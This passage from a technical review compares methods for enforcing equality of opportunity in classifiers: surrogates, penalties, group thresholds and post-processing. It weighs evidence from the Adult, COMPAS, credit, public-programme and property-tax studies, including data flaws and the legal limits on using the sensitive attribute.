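None of the three stable surrogates was best in every respect. The log-sigmoid upper bound cannot break down, but it gave worse predicted probabilities, perhaps because it penalizes confident predictions. The plain sigmoid was slightly less accurate on the large datasets, possibly because it creates more local optima. The log-sigmoid difference has the weakest guarantee, but it performed very well and never broke down in the experiments. The ReLU has the same slopes as the log-sigmoid difference far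 from the threshold, but it broke down in some experiments and converged much more slowly.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of surrogate. SearchFair needs a convex loss, so on Faces of the World it had to use a simpler kernel model, which was much less accurate than the deep networks. The kernel model's gap was zero on the training data but not exactly zero on the test data because of sampling noise.

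### Hard constraints and penalties

Khatti and colleagues kept the surrogate fixed and compared hard constraints with penalties, using a network with two hidden layers on the Adult dataset and a linear model on data about US law students. The constrained models lost less accuracy, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of constraints, because the constraint limited the ratio of the groups' approval rates while the penalty acted on the squared difference between them.

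The constrained models on Adult had the following accuracies on the training data when the limit on the ratio was 0.8:

| Constraint | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratio of approval rates | 81.4% |
| "Equal impact", a second measure that the paper does not define | 84.6% |
| Both | 75.7% |
| Constant classifier | 75.6% |

With both constraints, the network is almost a constant classifier, although it satisfies every limit. The first row also shows why such figures don't apply to equality of opportunity. A perfect classifier would lose no accuracy under equality of opportunity, but to reach a ratio of 0.8 it would have to predict a high income for nearly 1,170 women with low incomes, which would lower its accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

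High accuracy is easy to reach on the law-school data, because a model that predicts success for every student is right 89.1% of the time. The constrained models reached between 89.5% and 90.1%.

Khatti and colleagues never test equality of opportunity, although one of their tables lists an "equal opportunity violation" of 0.70 for Adult. That number is the share of men among high earners in the data minus the share of women, and the gap in true positive rates could still be zero.

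### Equal opportunity with many sensitive attributes

Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2024), in *FAIRRET*, did test equality of opportunity. They built a library of fairness penalties that a programmer can add to the loss of any network. Their experiments use the Taiwanese credit-default data, Bank Marketing, law-school data and ACSIncome, a newer and larger US census dataset than Adult. Each dataset has several sensitive attributes, none of which the network receives as input. They trained the network with ten random seeds at each penalty weight.

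Their penalties apply to predicted probabilities, so the surrogate is the plain sigmoid. The simpler penalty, SmoothMax, compares each group's average probability with the overall average and penalises a smooth version of the largest relative deviation. Within a group, it pushes everyone's probability in the same direction by the same amount.

The second penalty penalises the distance from the model's predictions to the nearest set of fair predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Predictions count as fair if each group's average probability among qualified people equals the overall average. If the groups do not overlap, one can show by calculus that the nearest fair predictions add the same constant to the score of every qualified person in a group. In the lending example, the constants are −0.40 in group A and 0.35 in group B, which bring both averages to 0.55.

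The penalty then pushes each score towards its fair counterpart, with a force equal to the difference between the two probabilities. The refused group B applicant at −0.2 has a probability of 0.45 and a fair counterpart of 0.54, so the penalty pushes this applicant's score up, which the tanh surrogate would not do. But equal averages still do not guarantee equal approvals. As with the fairness layer, the shifted scores would change the gap from 0.25 to −0.25.

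Both penalties reduced unfairness under equality of opportunity and demographic parity with little loss of predictive performance, and the distance-based one did better. Buyl and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen qualified person scores higher than a randomly chosen unqualified one. AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores, so it does not show how many decisions became wrong. They also defined unfairness using average probabilities instead of decisions. The results therefore support using the penalties in training, but do not show how much enforcing equality of opportunity reduces accuracy.

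Buyl and colleagues compared the new penalties with three methods from the Fair Fairness Benchmark, a 2023 project in which Han and colleagues put methods for fair training into common code and ran more than 45,000 experiments. Han and colleagues found that HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence between predictions and the sensitive attribute, gave the best compromise between fairness and performance. All three methods did worse than the new penalties, partly because they handle only one sensitive attribute and are designed for independence, which is closer to demographic parity than to equality of opportunity. The new penalties still did better when Buyl and colleagues measured unfairness for that single attribute, but this did not remove the difference in fairness criteria.

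Asiaee and Aryan tested their fair version of boosting against ordinary boosting, reweighting and the reductions approach on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They ran up to 100 rounds on each of ten random splits and measured the true equal-opportunity gap. They describe the trade-offs between accuracy and fairness as competitive. Their tests of demographic parity were less favourable: reweighting often did as well, and the reductions approach could reach smaller gaps but lost more accuracy. With tight limits, their method can stop early because a rule that does well on the adjusted weights may be wrong more than half the time on the original ones.

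### Does fairness need to enter training at all?

If the bank knows each applicant's group, the most accurate fair rule needs only a threshold for each group, so it can train the best ordinary model it can and choose the thresholds afterwards.

Cruz and Hardt tested this approach in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), using thousands of models on several tabular datasets. They used equalized odds, a stricter criterion than equal opportunity. They wanted to correct two faults in earlier studies, which compared methods that started from different underlying models and ended at different levels of unfairness.

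Their remedy, *unprocessing*, reverses a fairness intervention. It takes a trained model, fair or not, and chooses the thresholds that maximize accuracy without any fairness constraint. In the earlier example with 200 applicants, a bank that also approves group B's middle cell has an accuracy of 82% and a gap of 0.11. Restoring a threshold of one half would raise its accuracy to 84%, the same as the best unconstrained rule. The fair model and the ordinary one therefore rank applicants equally well and differ only in their thresholds.

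Cruz and Hardt took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and set its group thresholds for each permitted level of unfairness. No other method they evaluated beat the resulting Pareto front. This is strong evidence against the claim, made in many papers, that other methods improve on post-processing, at least for tabular data and classifiers that are allowed to use the sensitive attribute.

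*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) gives figures for equality of opportunity. It starts from the pairs of true and false positive rates that each group can reach. Each threshold gives one pair, and choosing at random between two thresholds can give any pair on the line between them. For equality of opportunity alone, one would look for pairs with the same true positive rate in both groups. In the example with 200 applicants, approving the high and middle cells in B gives a true positive rate of 0.81 and a false positive rate of 0.21. Approving the high cell and 52% of the middle cell in A gives 0.81 and 0.17.

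With several criteria, a linear program finds the best combination of points, and the method reaches those points by randomising some decisions. Jiang and Dobriban trained a neural network on 30% of each dataset, used 35% to adjust its decisions and tested on the remaining 35%, with 50 random seeds. They compared their method with an earlier one by Xian and Zhao that handles fewer criteria, and set the tolerance at 0.05 for each criterion. The gap is the largest difference in true positive rates between any two groups.

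| Adjustment after training | COMPAS, two groups: accuracy, gap | ACSIncome, five groups: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68%, 0.27 | 79%, 0.24 |
| Xian and Zhao, for demographic parity | 67%, 0.04 | 78%, 0.07 |
| Xian and Zhao, for equalized odds | 67%, 0.09 | 78%, 0.06 |
| Jiang and Dobriban, for four criteria | 61%, 0.03 | 69%, 0.05 |

On both datasets, adjusting the decisions removes most of the gap and lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. In the second row, the gap on COMPAS among people with the other label also fell, from 0.19 to 0.03, so the finding does not depend on which label counts as favourable. The accuracy loss on COMPAS is about the same as MAMO-fair's, although MAMO-fair used a different network and different data splits.

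The fourth row requires demographic parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and predictive parity all at once. Predictive parity means that favourable predictions are correct equally often in every group. Combining these criteria causes the large drop in accuracy. Even an oracle that chose its adjustments on the test data reached only 62% accuracy on COMPAS and 69% on ACSIncome.

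In a separate experiment on ACSIncome, Jiang and Dobriban used Xian and Zhao's method to enforce equality of opportunity alone, with a tolerance of 0.10. The equal-opportunity gap fell from 0.25 to 0.11. Accuracy was 79%, compared with 78% for the unadjusted network, so there was no measurable loss of accuracy, but the gap in predictive parity rose from 0.23 to 0.31.

Thresholds are also easy to change later. COSMOS and MOSEL allow similar adjustments through their preference vector, but they need a special network, and on the credit-default data MOSEL did no better than group thresholds.

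### The case for group-blind training

Group thresholds require knowing every applicant's group at decision time, which Bendekgey and Sudderth argue is often impractical. A photograph or a product review rarely comes with a record of the person's sex, and some people prefer not to disclose it. Training with a surrogate does not require the attribute for everyone, even in the training data. On Yelp and Faces of the World, people of unknown sex counted toward the ordinary loss but not the fairness term.

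The second objection is that group thresholds treat otherwise identical applicants differently. Bendekgey and Sudderth call this another form of unfairness and note that it can be illegal in some domains. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants by race or sex, and a higher threshold for one sex would appear to violate it. US employment rules can also penalise an employer whose hiring rates differ too much between groups. An employer may therefore need to narrow that gap without using group membership in its decisions.

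A bank could instead estimate each applicant's group from the other features and use that estimate to adjust its decisions. Bendekgey and Sudderth consider this morally little better than using the group itself, and add that such methods often fail to reduce unfairness by much.

The moral objection also applies at least partly to their own approach. The best group-blind rule sets thresholds according to an applicant's likely group, and a network trained with a fairness penalty can learn the same pattern without calculating that likelihood. For example, if an occupation is common among qualified women and rare among qualified men, the penalty can raise the score of everyone in that occupation. Two people with identical features still get the same decision, which may matter legally, but the features count partly because of what they reveal about sex.

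Closing the gap can also reduce accuracy far more for a bank that is not allowed to use the attribute, so Cruz and Hardt's finding is of limited use to it. Bendekgey and Sudderth kept the attribute out of the inputs for every method they ran, as did Buyl and colleagues, which makes their comparisons relevant to that bank. But neither team tested the obvious alternative of training an ordinary model and then applying the best group-blind thresholds to it, so their experiments cannot show whether a surrogate does better.

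### What a fair comparison must hold constant

If one method lowers a neural network's accuracy from 85% to 83% and another lowers a logistic regression's from 82% to 81.5%, the second loses less accuracy, but the first gives the more accurate classifier. A comparison should therefore start both methods from the same type of model and the same features, or use unprocessing to measure how good the underlying models are.

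A comparison between surrogates and group thresholds should give both methods the same computing time and the same amount of data. On Adult, Khatti and colleagues used 101 hours of processor time for 16 training runs with the smoothed-step surrogate. In that time, someone using group thresholds could train many ordinary models and keep the most accurate one, since choosing thresholds takes almost no time. Jiang and Dobriban set aside more records for adjusting decisions than for training, and a method that builds fairness into training could have learned from both sets.

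Methods that use the sensitive attribute at decision time should be compared only with other methods that do. Otherwise, the measured difference may mostly reflect the benefit of having that information, which raised accuracy by about 19 points in the example with 200 applicants.

Researchers can compare methods by varying each one's settings until the true gaps on test data match, or by comparing whole curves of accuracy against the gap. The test set must also be large enough to distinguish the methods, and the COMPAS test set is usually too small.

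## Evidence from corrected data, lending profit and public programmes

A larger test set makes the measured gap more precise, but it cannot fix the unusual prediction task in Adult, the unreliable labels in COMPAS, or the omission of rejected applicants from credit data. A loss of accuracy on these datasets also does not translate directly into a lender's profit or the number of people a public programme helps.

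### Adult's $50,000 cut-off

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the Adult dataset from the original survey records, with exact incomes for 49,531 people. The median US income in 1994 was $26,000. Adult's $50,000 threshold was at the 76th percentile overall, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting that nearly all of them earn less than $50,000. Although models often do worse on disadvantaged groups, a standard logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women.

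Because they had exact incomes, Ding and colleagues could set the cut-off anywhere between $6,000 and about $70,000 and train a new model for each one. They enforced equality of opportunity with the reductions approach during training and with group thresholds afterwards. Enforcing it reduced accuracy much more at cut-offs near $25,000 than near $50,000. At high cut-offs, so few people had the favourable label that the margins of error on the gap were too wide to compare the methods.

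A rough calculation suggests that the accuracy losses at $50,000 are small partly because few women in the data earn more than that. High-earning women make up 3.7% of the Adult records that Khatti and colleagues trained on, and the unconstrained model of Padh and colleagues had a gap of 0.18. If a model closes that gap by approving more women, the extra women it correctly approves must make up 0.18 × 3.7%, or 0.67%, of all records. If 40% of the extra women approved are high earners, the model also wrongly approves another 1.0% of records, so accuracy falls by 0.33 percentage points. If three times as many women were above the cut-off, closing the same gap would lower accuracy by one point.

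### Replacement census data

Ding and colleagues also built five new prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a much larger census dataset. The figures are for the whole United States in 2018.

| Task: predict whether | Records | Constant classifier | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| a worker earns over $50,000 (ACSIncome) | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| a person on a low income has public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
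| a young adult has stayed at the same address for a year | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| an adult has a job | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| a worker commutes for more than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

The gap in true positive rates between White and Black people remained with better data. On the rebuilt 1994 data, an unconstrained model had a true positive rate of 58.0% for White people and 46.5% for Black people, a gap of 0.115. On the 2018 income data, the rates were 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 0.148. The two tasks are not quite the same, because the cut-off stayed at $50,000 while incomes rose. In the 2018 data, 37% of people were above the cut-off, compared with 24% in 1994.

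The loss of accuracy also depends on where the data come from. When Ding and colleagues used group thresholds to enforce demographic parity on income predictions, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others. A model that satisfied parity in one state could violate it in another. Between 2014 and 2018, however, the fairness of a model trained on the 2014 data hardly changed, while its accuracy fell slightly. The loss measured on Adult alone is therefore a poor guide to the loss elsewhere, even for the same task.

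Ding and colleagues conjecture that no method will beat adjusting the thresholds of the best unconstrained classifier on these datasets, because boosted trees are already close to the best possible accuracy. Cruz and Hardt later found the same pattern in their large comparison of methods.

### Too many reoffenders in COMPAS

ProPublica collected arrest records up to the end of March 2016 to find out who was rearrested within two years. Only defendants screened before April 2014 had two full years of follow-up. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica applied this cut-off to people who were not rearrested but not to those who were. The data therefore include 998 defendants with later screening dates, all of whom were rearrested.

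The table compares the published data with Barenstein's corrected version. The predictions are COMPAS's own risk scores, with medium and high risk combined. The accuracies and the last two rows can be calculated from the counts and error rates Barenstein reports.

| | Published data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Share rearrested within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
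| Accuracy of the COMPAS scores | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of the best constant classifier | 54.9% | 63.8% |
| True positive rate, Black defendants | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| True positive rate, White defendants | 0.765 | 0.765 |

With "no rearrest" as the favourable label, the equal-opportunity gap is 0.213 in both versions of the data. The error added only people with the unfavourable label, and the true positive rate is calculated only from people with the favourable one.

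The error matters more for estimating the loss of accuracy. Replacing the COMPAS scores with a constant classifier would lower accuracy by about 10 points in the published data but by only two in the corrected data. A fair model that lost three points would therefore look reasonable on the published data, but on the corrected data it would be less accurate than the constant classifier. A model trained on the corrected data would probably do better than the old scores, so the true margin may be wider than two points, but Barenstein did not retrain any models.

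The benchmark experiments almost certainly contain this error. In the cleaned version that Le Quy and colleagues describe, 54.5% of defendants have the favourable label, which is close to the share in the published data and well below the corrected share of 63.8%.

### Rearrest is not reoffending

Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that datasets like COMPAS should not serve as general benchmarks, because no one can observe crime directly. An arrest depends on the police as well as on the person, and the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, so the errors in the label are related to race. Restricting the data to violent crime does not solve this, because the chance that a violent offence leads to an arrest also varies with race.

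An invented example shows the effect on the true positive rate. Two groups each have 100 defendants, of whom 60 do not reoffend and 40 do. In both groups, a model rates 80% of those who do not reoffend and 40% of those who do as low risk. The police catch 30 of the 40 reoffenders in group A but only 10 of the 40 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend (rated low risk) | 60 (48) | 60 (48) |
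| Reoffended without a rearrest (rated low risk) | 10 (4) | 30 (12) |
| True positive rate among people who did not reoffend | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate among people without a rearrest | 52/70 = 0.74 | 60/90 = 0.67 |

The model treats law-abiding people in both groups equally, but the recorded labels show a gap of 0.08 in favour of group A. Training on these labels would close this false gap by lowering scores in A or raising them in B, leaving law-abiding people in the heavily policed group worse off. Blum and Stangl's recovery theorem does not help here because, in their model, people who deserve favourable labels lose them, whereas undetected reoffenders have favourable labels they do not deserve.

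Bao and colleagues also note that the two-year window includes arrests made after the original case had closed, when a pretrial prediction no longer applies. They add that judges can override a risk score, and some studies suggest they do so more often for Black defendants. Equal true positive rates in the model therefore do not guarantee equal treatment in court. Fabris and colleagues warn that a model's accuracy and fairness may both differ considerably from what researchers measure on biased data.

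### Repayment is unknown for rejected applicants

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Statisticians call such outcomes *selective labels*. The COMPAS data have the same problem, because defendants cannot be rearrested while they are in detention.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women would repay a loan. The bank's old model approved 80 of the men and 40 of the women, so its records contain only those 120 people. A new model approves 90% of the men and 90% of the women in those records, so its measured gap is zero. It would also approve 20% of the creditworthy men and women whom the old model rejected. In total it would approve 72 + 4 = 76 of the men but only 36 + 12 = 48 of the women, a true gap of 0.28.

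The fairness term adds up values for people with a recorded favourable label. Rejected applicants have no label, so neither a better surrogate nor a larger sample of past borrowers would reveal this gap. The bank could get the missing labels by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but some of them would default.

The Taiwanese credit-default data include only existing credit-card customers. Results on these data show how a model treats people who already have credit, but cannot show whether creditworthy men and women have the same chance of getting it.

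### What fairness costs a lender in profit

Accuracy weights a refused good customer and an approved defaulter equally, but a lender may lose more from one than from the other. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, therefore measured profit per euro lent. They assumed that a good loan earns 26.64% and that a default costs the lender nothing in 55% of cases, the whole loan in 10%, and a random share of it in the rest. They used seven credit datasets with between 1,000 and 307,511 applicants, including the Taiwanese data, and compared applicants under 25 with older ones.

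Their fairness measure combines the gaps in true and false positive rates. The table gives average changes relative to an ordinary model.

| Method | How it works | Profit | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Resamples the training data to balance labels across groups | −23.0% | −61.2% |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters features so that they reveal less about the group | −10.6% | −4.5% |
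| Prejudice remover | Penalises dependence between predictions and group | −4.3% | −9.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains against a second network that guesses the group | −13.9% | −3.0% |
| Meta fair algorithm | Limits the ratio between the groups' rates | −7.3% | +20.9% |
| Reject option classification | Changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group | −30.7% | −74.6% |
| Equalized odds processor | Adjusts decisions after training to equalise error rates | −59.7% | +11.1% |
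| Platt scaling | Recalibrates the scores within each group | −27.0% | +108.5% |

Kozodoi and colleagues could reduce the unfairness measure below 0.2 at an average cost of 4.91% of profit by choosing the best models from all the runs. Reducing it to zero cost more than 35%. They conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination substantially at a low cost.

A target of 0.2 is loose, however, because the measure is half the absolute value of the *sum* of the two gaps. If the false positive rates are equal, a value of 0.2 permits an equal-opportunity gap of 0.4, which is larger than the initial gap in most of the benchmark experiments. A value of zero does not guarantee fairness either, because a true positive gap of 0.1 and a false positive gap of −0.1 cancel out.

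The profit formula as printed also counts refused good applicants twice, once as interest the bank does not earn and again as a cost. If a bank approved no defaulters and 90% of its good applicants, it would earn 10% less than if it approved all the good ones, but the formula gives a drop of 20%. The formula therefore exaggerates the loss from methods that refuse more good applicants.

The poor result for the equalized odds processor conflicts with the studies in which threshold adjustment lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Small samples may explain part of the difference. Kozodoi and colleagues fitted this method on one fifth of the training data at a time, or 120 applicants on the smallest dataset, about 23 of them under 25. The method also had to equalise false positive rates as well as true positive rates. Each of these is reason enough not to treat the 60% loss of profit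 as an estimate of what equal true positive rates would cost a bank.

### How much performance lenders will give up

Under US fair-lending law, a lender whose model produces disparities may have to consider a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that serves the same business purpose with smaller disparities. Courts and regulators have not defined how well the alternative must perform. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), three tests recur in practice. An alternative is acceptable if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's on the chosen metric, falls within the current model's confidence interval, or still exceeds that of an earlier version of the lender's system.

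MAMO-fair loses about one point on Adult, so it would pass the one-to-two-point test. The confidence-interval test depends on the amount of data. A lender that tests a model with 82% accuracy on 6,000 customers has a 95% margin of error of about one point, while a lender with 600,000 customers has a margin of about 0.1 points. The larger lender could therefore reject an alternative that the smaller one would have to accept.

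These tolerances do not measure what fairer models actually lose. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending as a case study to compare the fairness and performance of ordinary types of model, such as logistic regression and random forests. This search needs no special training method, but it can only find a fair model if one of the ordinary models happens to be fair.

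### Four public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four projects involving programmes that can help only a fixed number of people. They worked with public agencies on three and built the fourth from public data.

| Setting | Outcome to predict | Number selected | Groups compared |
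|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 500 people | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Serious safety violation | 500 properties | Neighbourhood income |
| School support, El Salvador | Student drops out | 10,000 students | Age relative to grade |
| Classroom crowdfunding, United States | Project misses its funding goal | 1,000 projects | School poverty |

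The favourable decision here is selection for the programme, so the true positive rate is the share of people in need whom the programme selects. Before any adjustment, this rate differed greatly between groups in every setting. It was 50% higher for White people in the mental-health programme, and the disparity reached 250% in the school programme. In an initial experiment on the mental-health data, every ordinary model had a large disparity, so choosing the fairest of them would not have solved the problem.

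Rodolfa and colleagues then used a separate threshold for each group. They chose the thresholds on past data so that the groups' true positive rates matched and the total number selected stayed the same. They tested these thresholds on people from a later period. Disparities shrank substantially. *Precision*, the share of those selected who were in need, changed by less than one percentage point in every setting, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

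A one-point drop in precision lowers accuracy very little. In the school programme, it replaces 100 at-risk students on a list of 10,000 with 100 who would have stayed in school anyway. That adds 200 errors among about 300,000 students, which lowers accuracy by 0.07 percentage points.

The small loss of precision is easier to understand when the list has a fixed length. If the last student selected from one group has a 52% chance of dropping out and the next in line from the other has a 48% chance, swapping them lowers the expected number of dropouts on the list by only 0.04. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that losses could be larger in programmes that can help more people, where closing a gap may require bigger changes to the thresholds. In the mental-health setting, however, precision hardly changed at any list length they tried.

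The disparities also look smaller when expressed as differences rather than ratios. About a quarter of the students, or 75,000 a year, drop out. If half of the 10,000 students selected are among them, the programme reaches only 6.7% of the dropouts. If it reached one group's dropouts at 2.5 times the rate of the other's, and both groups had the same number of dropouts, the equal-opportunity gap would be about 0.06. The unconstrained gap in the benchmark experiment on Adult was three times as large. A small loss here is therefore compatible with a larger loss for a bank that approves most of its applicants.

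Rodolfa and colleagues also tried training with a fairness constraint, using a method by Zafar and colleagues on the mental-health data. When they selected the 500 people with the highest scores, the selection was no fairer than an ordinary model's and far less fair than one made with group thresholds. The constraint applies to everyone the classifier labels positive, not to the 500 highest scores. The tanh surrogate would have the same problem, because it compares the groups at a score of zero. To avoid this, a developer would have to subtract the programme's cut-off from the scores during training, and that cut-off moves as the model changes.

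These projects provide good evidence that thresholds set on past data continue to work on later cases. They do not test differentiable surrogates, and Padh, Ruchte, Celik, Hu, Mondal and their colleagues all tested the tanh surrogate on benchmark data rather than in a working programme. The labels also have familiar weaknesses. A return to jail, for example, depends partly on policing, as rearrest does in COMPAS. Because the tests used historical records, they show whom the programmes would have selected, but not whether being selected would have helped them.

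### Property tax and the value of better information

The property-tax study by Smith and colleagues covers 26 million home sales in 2,844 US counties. They improved valuations by adding data on property characteristics instead of imposing a fairness constraint. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those.

The original models used only three characteristics and were easy to improve on, so a second experiment started from the counties' existing valuations and added neighbourhood data from the census. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties. Of these, both improved in 229 and they moved in opposite directions in nine. In most counties, the extra data made no clear difference.

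More accurate valuations do not always make property tax fairer. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their valuations four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Appeals usually lower a valuation, so even those that correct real errors can shift the tax burden towards cheaper homes.

Smith and colleagues caution that trade-offs may be more common where valuation models are already close to the best possible. This fits the benchmark results, which mostly start from a well-trained model and hold its information fixed. The study cannot show how much accuracy would be lost by equalising true positive rates, because valuing a home is not a yes/no decision.
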